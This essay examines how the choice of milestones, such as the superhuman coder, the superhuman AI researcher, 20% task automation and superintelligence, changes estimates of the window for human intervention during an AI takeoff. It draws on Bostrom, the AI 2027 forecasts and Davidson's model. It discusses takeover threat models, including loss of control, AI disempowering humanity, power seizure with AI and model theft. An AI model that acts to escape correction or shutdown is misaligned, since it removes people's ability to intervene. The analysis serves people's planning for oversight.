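# When the window for human intervention in AI takeoff opens and closes: how the choice of milestones changes the estimate

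## What an intervention window is and how it is measured

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in key kinds of work to ability far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether that would take days, years or decades, and some people doubt it will happen at all. If AI systems, or the people commanding them, could do something irreversible during a takeoff, its length limits how long everyone else has to pause the work, restrain the systems or change who controls them. The intervention window is the period in which people could still change the outcome, measured from a chosen opening event to a chosen closing event.

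In September 2026 a group of researchers and policy leaders warned in a GovAI paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, that once such an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bradley Olson (2026) reported for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the research could add the equivalent of millions more workers. These systems would then help build better successors, and years of progress might fit into months or less. The group also says that an explosion is far from certain, since scarce computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns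 could each prevent it.

On that wording, the window ends roughly when the explosion starts. Other forecasters measure the time from about that same event to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking work. Both groups may expect the same events and still give very different answers to "how long would we have?"

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that many people who now agree human-level AI is near still disagree about the risk because they expect different takeoffs. On the fast view, fully automated AI research leads within months to vastly superhuman AI, which then produces centuries' worth of new technology in months or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production before runaway progress begins, and the change takes years. Cotra suspects that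 most sceptics expect no takeoff and think automated research would speed science up modestly or only keep it from stalling.

### Subtracting one date from another

The window itself is a subtraction:

window = closing date − opening date

People cannot use all of it, because they have to notice the danger and then do something about it. What remains is the usable window:

usable window = window − time to notice − time to act

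*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what contributes to those two delays. The dangerous activity has to be observable, and someone has to trace it to its source. The people responsible need real authority to step in and a way to interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. This gets harder as AI-run activity spreads across infrastructure and institutions, so even a system with a working off switch can be very slow to turn off.

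The usable time in a window is sensitive to the window's length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window lasts twelve months and a government needs four months to recognise the problem and six to agree on a response and enforce it. That leaves two usable months. If AI progress runs somewhat faster and the window shrinks to nine months, there is no particular reason to expect the government's delays to shrink too. Shortening the window by a quarter would then remove all the usable time, and the response would arrive a month late. Preparation adds usable time, because a government that has already agreed on a response needs less time to act.

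Whether to subtract both delays also depends on which event opens the window. If the window opens when a government becomes aware of the danger, it already excludes the time taken to notice, so subtracting that time would count it twice.

A further complication is that nobody knows either date. Forecasters give a spread of possible dates for each event, and while the averages of two spreads subtract cleanly, the medians in general do not. The safer procedure is to simulate many futures, measure the window inside each one, and look at the spread of the results. This matters especially when the dates move together. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, futures in which the early milestones come sooner also tend to have faster takeoffs. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, was unsure that this link is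 right, since a late takeoff might start with far more computing power already in place.)

### The same illness, a longer survival

In cancer screening, a measured duration can grow just because its starting point moves. Suppose a patient is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and dies at 70. Doctors record three years of survival. If screening had found the same tumour at 64 and the patient had still died at 70, they would have recorded six. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* also describes a three-year gap for cancers of the mouth. This effect, called lead-time bias, can badly distort the usual statistics, because a patient who would have counted as a death within five years of diagnosis now counts as a five-year survivor. *Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* points out that the added years may only be extra time spent knowing about the disease.

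Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing death rates among screened and unscreened people, which do not depend on the date of diagnosis. In a randomised trial, they can also measure everyone's survival from the day of random assignment.

An intervention window can stretch in the same way. A forecaster who opens it at an earlier milestone will report a longer window, even though it closes on the same date and people have no more time to act. Cotra describes a version of this in existing forecasts. People who expect "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do almost everything) within a year or two tend to use the term for a less capable AI than others do. Because they place AGI earlier, their takeoff from AGI to superintelligence looks long.

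Early diagnosis does save lives when doctors can treat a small tumour better than a large one. Similarly, an early opening milestone is useful if people would act on it, but the length of the interval can't show whether they would.

### Bostrom's clock

The choice of endpoints goes back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom plots the ability of the most advanced machine against time. Takeoff begins when the curve reaches a "human baseline", the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. This baseline stays fixed at about its 2014 level. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

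Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between those two points and describes what people could do in each case. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could apply existing institutions and systems to the problem but would not have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations made beforehand.

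Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. The argument rests on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply around human level, as people invested more money and attention and the system began to help improve itself, while recalcitrance stayed low.

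Two other points on the same curve could have served as endpoints. One is the "crossover", after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. The other is the "civilization baseline", where one system matches all of humanity combined. Measuring to either point would make every takeoff shorter, and could change a takeoff's classification from moderate to fast even though the underlying events were the same.

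The crossover matters even more, because much of the dispute over Bostrom's argument concerns what happens before it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, splits the argument into two stages, from human level to crossover and from crossover to superintelligence. Its author was not persuaded, and thought the most controversial premise was the first-stage claim that either growth is already explosive before the crossover or the crossover is near. A reader who rejects that premise but accepts the second stage should expect a long takeoff if it is measured from human level, as Bostrom measures it, and a short one if it is measured from the crossover.

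The length of a takeoff also differs from the length of the window. Bostrom notes that outsiders might step in before takeoff starts, if they believed a project was getting close. The window can also close while AI is still improving, if someone secures lasting power during the takeoff. Some later work treats the two lengths as the same. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines a hard takeoff as a rapid one with no opportunity for human intervention, and a soft takeoff as a slow one with ample opportunity for it. These definitions are convenient for a risk diagram, but they assume that the speed of a takeoff determines whether people can intervene. Whether a one-year takeoff leaves a government plenty of opportunity or none might depend on whether that government has a plan.

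### Capability, awareness and power

The events on Bostrom's curve and the best-known milestones in recent forecasts are all capability milestones, meaning that they concern what a machine can do. One is the superhuman coder, which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, which does all the thinking work of AI research better than the best human researchers.

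Awareness milestones concern what people know, such as when a government's leaders realize that AI research is running itself. Power milestones concern who can control whom. One is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Another is loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems.

Intervention depends most directly on whether people know there is something to stop and whether they are still able to stop it. A capability milestone affects the chance of intervention only by changing one or the other, and it is less closely related to either than it may seem.

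*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that ambitious people could take and entrench complete control of a country, or of an AI company, with AI at some intermediate level of ability. Stronger systems developed later would not remedy this, most obviously because the people who had seized power would control them. If that happened, an estimate that used superintelligence as the closing milestone would put the end of the intervention window too late.

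An AI's power can also lag behind its intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats rapid catastrophe as a chain with separate thresholds for intelligence, knowledge, control, competence and supremacy, so a break in any link stops the fast route. If the danger depends on new physical technology, the AI has to test its ideas in the world, and slow testing delays it however intelligent it is. The AI can cross the thresholds quickly if the decisive leverage is purely digital, or if a machine capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow set of permissions guards it. On this account, two equally intelligent AI systems could leave people with very different amounts of time to intervene.

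Awareness also develops on its own schedule. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's largest error was on public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, which showed no change in the survey chosen to measure it. The forecasters doubted the survey because AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. The result is therefore weak evidence about public attention, but it shows that awareness milestones are hard to date even after the fact.

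Capability is easier to extrapolate than political attention, which is probably why most of the quantitative work deals with it. Forecasters have benchmark scores, company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, but no comparable trend line for political attention. Every milestone in the *AI Futures Model* is a capability, so its takeoff figures give the time from one capability to another and do not estimate when any government would notice. In December 2025 one of its builders, Eli Lifland, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance within three years.

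These forecasts also leave out the possibility that someone intervenes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and also called for a pause. The forecast and the call for a pause are consistent, because a deadline is most useful when it describes what happens if nobody acts. But a successful intervention would move the closing date in such a forecast.

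Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) distinguishes six events people may be counting down to. They include a particular capability, some impact on the physical world, a visible AI takeover and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The list does not include the moment when people find out.

Numerical forecasts of power are rarer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. In that summary, Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without any slowing down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Whether or when such an AI would take power is a separate estimate.

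## Windows that open at a superhuman coder

The takeoff forecast that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 measures takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder. The argument for starting there is that an AI that writes excellent code would speed up AI research, even though it wouldn't yet have taken anything over.

### The case for starting with coding

AI research consists roughly of choosing experiments and carrying them out. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue in *Takeoff Forecast* that AI will master carrying them out first. Developers have plenty of code to train AI on, and automated tests can check much of a program. No comparable test shows whether a piece of research contributed much to the field.

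Recent evidence fits this, with a qualification. The usual measure of an AI's coding ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seems to be about 20 times longer than on the test suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, though, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. AI may well automate testable code first, without automating the rest of a coder's job soon after.

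Forecasters can also track progress towards this milestone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made a simple extrapolation of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift at leading companies was 2, that the gain over unaided work (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mean full automation of coding. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, reaching full automation in the spring of 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but admitted that they might have unconsciously picked parameters that suited their existing views.

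The best argument for opening the window at a superhuman coder may be that people still direct the work at that point. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case, elite human scientists manage large teams of AI agents that rapidly carry out their ideas. Those scientists would see the change firsthand, and the company would still need them.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that progress speeds up from the superhuman coder onward, because it has already started to speed up. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. A window that opens at the superhuman coder leaves out any acceleration before that point.

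### The four milestones and the gaps between them

Kokotajlo and Lifland define their milestones more exactly than the names suggest.

- A *superhuman coder* exists when a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking them up or ranking them.
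- A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same numerical conditions for the whole job of the best human researcher. Since coding is part of that job, this milestone can't come before the superhuman coder.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researchers. Its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice the superhuman AI researcher's lead over the company's median researcher, on a logarithmic scale of how valuable their work is.
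- *Superintelligence* extends this to every kind of thinking work. Its lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one.

A company could at least try to measure whether an AI meets the first two definitions. It would be much harder to tell when an AI had met the last two, because they depend on extending a human scale well past its top end.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the number of human-only years, meaning the time human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more computing power. The medians are 4, 19 and 95 years.

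Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 4 years by splitting the possibilities into three cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one, so the stage takes no time. They gave 25% to the case where the coder lacks some skills but developers can train them without extra computing power, which would take people about two years. In the remaining 60%, either the training needs much more computing power or the gap is a scientific problem, and people would need about five years. Setting aside the 15% case, they settled on a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

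The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research effort improving an AI's research ability by a fixed factor. Suppose people need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to build a superhuman one. Total effort has then grown from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 to 33.75 years, a difference of about 19 years. If the superhuman AI took ten more years instead of five, total effort would have doubled to 20 years. It would then have to double twice more, to 80, so the stage would take 60 years.

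Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same kind of rule for the last stage, assuming about one and a half more jumps of that size. This gave an estimate of 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to 1 million years. They thought the top end was probably too high.

### How much AI speeds up the research

A research speed-up of 5 means one week of work with AI advances the algorithms as far as five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

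The figure of 5 comes from several smaller effects. A company could put all its chips behind its most urgent project for a while, because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. It could also run smaller experiments and lose fewer of them to bugs. These effects and a few others multiplied to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10.

The same approach gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They put more trust in two estimates, 26 and 24, that drew on small surveys of AI researchers, so they used 25.

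The last two speed-ups are based on a survey of eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. For "research taste" alone, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, the median answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps beyond a superhuman one. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. A slightly smaller final increase, of 8 times, gives 2,000 for superintelligence.

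### Turning human-only years into months

The speed-up grows during each stage, so dividing the human-only years by a single number won't give the right answer. Suppose a stage contains *H* human-only years of work, and the speed-up grows exponentially with research progress from m₀ at the start to m₁ at the end. After *x* of those years of work, the speed-up is:

m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(x/H)

Each small slice of work takes its human-only length divided by the speed-up at that point. Adding up all the slices gives:

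calendar time = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

For the first stage this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.40 years.

| Stage | Human-only years | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
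| Whole takeoff | 118 | 5 to 2,000 | 10.3 months |

The formula is a simplified reconstruction. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran simulations that drew the human-only years from wide distributions, and reported median stage lengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The formula gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16. Its first figure is higher mainly because it leaves out the 15% of futures in which the first stage takes no time.

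The three simulated medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the assumed start in March 2027. The total is longer because every stage has a long tail of slow outcomes, and one slow stage is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence is very wide, from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

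The first stage, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, contains about 3% of the work but takes nearly half the time. A forecaster who opened the window at the superhuman researcher would therefore report 5.5 months instead of 10.3.

The length of the window depends heavily on the first speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland called "just a guess". The first stage lasts 6.1 months if the speed-up at the superhuman coder is 3.4, the bottom of their range, and 3.1 months if it is 10. They kept the speed-ups fixed in their simulations and listed this as a limitation.

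Other inputs matter just as much. If the second stage takes 60 human-only years instead of 19, it lasts 11.3 months instead of 3.6. If each speed-up stayed at its starting level until the next milestone, the whole takeoff would last about 23 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected slower progress, with combined medians of 0.55 years for the first stage and one year for the second.

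### Whether such speed-ups are possible

Some people object that a few slow tasks would hold back everything else. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, then on this argument research can never go more than ten times faster. The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up part of a computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so researchers would learn more from each one even though it would take as long as before.

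That reply holds only if there is a lot of room for improvement above the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is, because the gap between median and top researchers is already large and they see no sign of returns levelling off near the top. They call this highly speculative, which seems right, because no one has observed research judgement far above the human range.

A second objection is that even a very clever researcher needs computing power to run experiments. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett of the forecasting group Epoch AI argue that self-reinforcing software progress would probably fade soon after it began, having made AI less than ten times more efficient. Further progress would then depend much more on building chips and data centres, and the window could last years.

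Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in economic terms, takes an intermediate position. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 50% chance that fully automated research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Under their own median estimates, 114 years of human-only progress would take less than six months after the same point. The units differ, since normal progress includes growth in computing power, but the disagreement is clearly large.

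### titotal's critique

In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long critique of the modelling behind *AI 2027*, mostly about the date of the superhuman coder. titotal objected to the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon comes more easily than the last, which can make the forecast horizon infinite within a few years. titotal also objected to how the model filled in research speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder. Lifland replied that titotal had found some mistakes, but that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility.

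The first objection affects when the window opens more than how long it lasts. The takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and measures from that date. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a revision to one version of the model moved a median date for the coder from 2028 to 2030. If every later milestone were also delayed by two years, the window would open later but last just as long.

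The objection about speed-ups is more relevant to the window, because the takeoff forecast also assumes that speed-ups grow exponentially between milestones. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project acknowledged a bug in how the old timelines model calculated speed-ups before the superhuman coder. The model had also failed to account properly for software improvements becoming harder to find. Correcting these faults and interpolating the speed-ups more cautiously made the forecast date of the superhuman coder about two years later. The takeoff forecast already allowed for diminishing returns, at least in its later stages, so the two-year correction doesn't apply in full to the window.

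### The automated coder

Along with those corrections, the forecasters changed the milestones. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts takeoff at an "automated coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer or 30 times as numerous as the staff.

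The definition of a superhuman AI researcher dropped the same two requirements. In the new model, such an AI has to fully automate AI research and match the research taste of the top human researcher. The forecasters also added a milestone before superintelligence, top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all thinking work. In the model, such an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare.

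These changes alter the window even if expectations about AI stay the same. Lifland describes the superhuman coder as "somewhat stronger" than the automated coder, so a window that opens at the automated coder will tend to be longer. A window that closes at top-expert-dominating AI will be shorter than one that closes at superintelligence.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the ways AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland gave a median takeoff of about two years, while another forecaster expected about one.

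The forecasters also compared the old and new models over the same interval, from superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the new model, there was a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

Most of the slowdown comes from a change in the ratio of the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took. In the old model this ratio was roughly 0.7, so the doublings kept getting faster. In the new model's median case it is 1.2, if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. Eight doublings take about three times as long as the first one alone at a ratio of 0.7, and more than sixteen times as long at 1.2. Growing computing power and better coding make the new model's takeoffs faster than this comparison suggests, but a self-sustaining explosion is no longer the typical result.

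That ratio is highly uncertain. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they get faster at least as sharply as in the old model. That 17% rises to 35% among simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. In the model, an early superhuman coder tends to be followed by a fast takeoff, partly because some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the coder arrives.

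This link makes titotal's first objection stronger than it was against the old forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which governs whether time-horizon doublings get easier, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. If assumptions about the opening date are wrong, the simulations that best match reality may also have a different typical takeoff length.

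### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because both ends of the window shifted by about the same amount, it would open sooner but last about as long.

The August update lengthened the forecast takeoff. The forecasters added to the model the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of them, Brendan Halstead, also manually adjusted the simulated time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum to allow for unknown delays, and capped many simulations at two, five or ten years because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware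 research.

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic then overturned much of this. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

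Their November update concentrates on superhuman researchers and top-expert-dominating AI, so it contains little about how long the first stage will last. It does suggest that the next stage, between those two milestones, will be short. The forecasters expect superhuman researchers in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them.

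Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to the METR report. The forecasters described their analysis of why the model had failed as highly preliminary. The recent acceleration is strong evidence that research is moving faster than they expected, but they haven't yet worked out which of their assumptions about takeoff it should change.

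### Closing at superhuman researchers

There is a case for closing the window at the superhuman AI researcher. From then on a company no longer needs human researchers, and by the figures in *AI 2027* its research runs 25 times faster than people could manage alone. Anyone following the work from outside would quickly fall behind.

The window is much shorter if it closes at the superhuman researcher, which arrives 4.8 months after the superhuman coder in the reconstruction. The imaginary government from earlier, with its ten months of delays, would be about five months late. If the window stayed open until superintelligence, the same government would finish with about a week to spare.

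But the milestone marks a capability, and the government's power to intervene doesn't necessarily change on the day an AI company reaches it. In the 15% of futures in which the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, a window between the two milestones has no length. Yet the company's managers could still turn off the system just after it reached both milestones, assuming they could have done so just before.

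People might still be able to intervene for some time after superhuman researchers arrive. Such researchers need a great deal of computing power, and their definition doesn't specify who controls it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which diverge only after superhuman researchers exist. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, yet puts the chance of superhuman researchers arriving that year at not far below even. These estimates suggest that in many possible futures, people can still change course after the researchers arrive.

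The chance to intervene could also end earlier. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. Thieves could also steal a superhuman coder and use it to build the researcher. Once a rival has a copy, stopping the original company no longer stops the work, even if no superhuman researcher exists yet.

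The company's own scientists lose some of their influence at this milestone. While the company depends on them, they can slow a project by refusing to work on it. Once AI can do their jobs, they can still warn others, but only someone with authority over the company or its computers can stop the research.

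## Windows that open at partial or full automation of AI research

AI was speeding up AI research well before it could replace a coder. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described leading companies as increasingly relying on AI throughout their research. By May, AI had automated a major component of the work and was speeding up everyone involved in it, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

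The main reason to have the window open before the superhuman coder is that less happens during a delay while progress is slow. The imaginary government from earlier needs ten months to notice a danger and act on it. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast, those ten months contain about as much progress as humans alone would make in a year. At 5 times, which was Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for a superhuman coder, they contain just over four years of human-only progress. At 25 times they contain about 21 years, and the rules the government had been drafting would apply to systems no longer in use.

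### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

The best-known forecast with an early start is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson forecast how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if switching to AI would be profitable, organisations could switch within a year by making it a priority, and there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. Nobody has to have actually switched, so the measured period could start while most people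 were still doing their jobs.

Davidson called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. The other end of the interval, AI able to do all cognitive work, is more clearly connected to intervention, because Davidson believed such AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

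The forecast treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. Both are measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Rising human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, takeoff would last eight years.

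A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised this to about twelve years. Letting AI contribute to research and to the economy cut it to about five. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with different inputs, the median was about three. One reason is that the inputs constrain each other: if human-level AI turns out to need little effective compute, the gap below it can't be very large.

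| Years from 20% to 100% automation | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Median | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The two columns come from the same simulations, but they differ because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case, AI automates 20% of research tasks early, while progress is still slow. By the time it automates 20% of tasks across the economy, it has already automated most of AI research and progress is faster. Counting research tasks instead of tasks across the economy therefore adds 1.4 years to the median window.

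These figures are less certain than they look. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the whole economy, not 2.9. Davidson's personal estimate, which allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays the model leaves out, kept the median at three years but widened the 80% range to 0.3 to 20 years. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year, so closing the window at superintelligence instead would lengthen it only modestly.

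Davidson considered measuring the window by economic growth instead, for example as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. This would be much easier to observe, but the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the study, warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous abilities. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could keep growth low while the AI kept improving.

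### What automating 20% of the work does to research speed

A share of tasks makes a slippery starting point, because the same share can mean very different research speeds. Suppose a share *f* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is then:

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Automating 20% of the work makes research at most 1.25 times as fast, and automating 80% makes it at most 5 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller if AI does the automated part quickly but not instantly. The last tasks to be automated raise the limit most. Going from 80% to 90% doubles it from 5 to 10, while going from nothing to 10% raises it by only about a tenth.

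In this formula, *f* has to be a share of the time the work takes. Suppose research consisted of ten kinds of task and AI automated two of them, or 20% of tasks. Research would speed up by about 5% if those two had taken up 5% of researchers' time, but would go twice as fast if they had taken up half.

Davidson's weights reduce this problem because wages roughly track time, but the weights describe the whole economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it might already have automated 40% of AI research, which would raise the limit from 1.25 to 1.67.

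Davidson also uses the formula, but as a minimum speed-up. In that model, people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, which alone produces a speed-up of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, which partly makes up for the shortage of everything else. For instance, a lab might have AI code fifty versions of an experiment so that its few good judges of experiments have more to choose from. With Davidson's best guess about how well one task can substitute for another, the maximum speed-up is the cube of the minimum.

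| Share automated | Speed-up if the mix of work stays fixed | Maximum on Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 5 | 125 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column assumes unlimited AI labour and leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so its larger numbers are probably unachievable. It also gives the boost at the moment of automation, before new ideas become harder to find. The middle column could also be too high if the people AI replaces can't do the remaining jobs. For example, someone who used to clean data may not be good at deciding which experiment to run.

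These formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate automation from a speed-up. If the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic is a boost to research work, the fixed-mix formula implies that AI had automated about 41% of that work, while Davidson's maximum implies about 16%. So even with a decent measurement of the speed-up, it isn't clear whether a window that opens when 20% of AI research is automated has opened.

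### GATE and faster algorithms

Davidson's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043. According to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts both came close on spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was 200% (quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's review of its 2025 predictions).

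That error affects the window's length as well as its date. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, their efficiency triples annually, which adds about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year to the speed Davidson assumed. If the distance stays the same, the simple eight-year estimate falls to under five years.

Epoch AI, a research group that helped code Davidson's model, published a successor of sorts, *GATE*, in 2025. GATE keeps the idea of a gap in effective compute but changes how investment works. Davidson assumed that spending would grow at certain rates once investors recognised AI's potential. GATE calculates how much an ideal planner would invest in chips, research and other capital to maximise people's consumption over time. In GATE, faster automation raises output, some of which pays for more AI.

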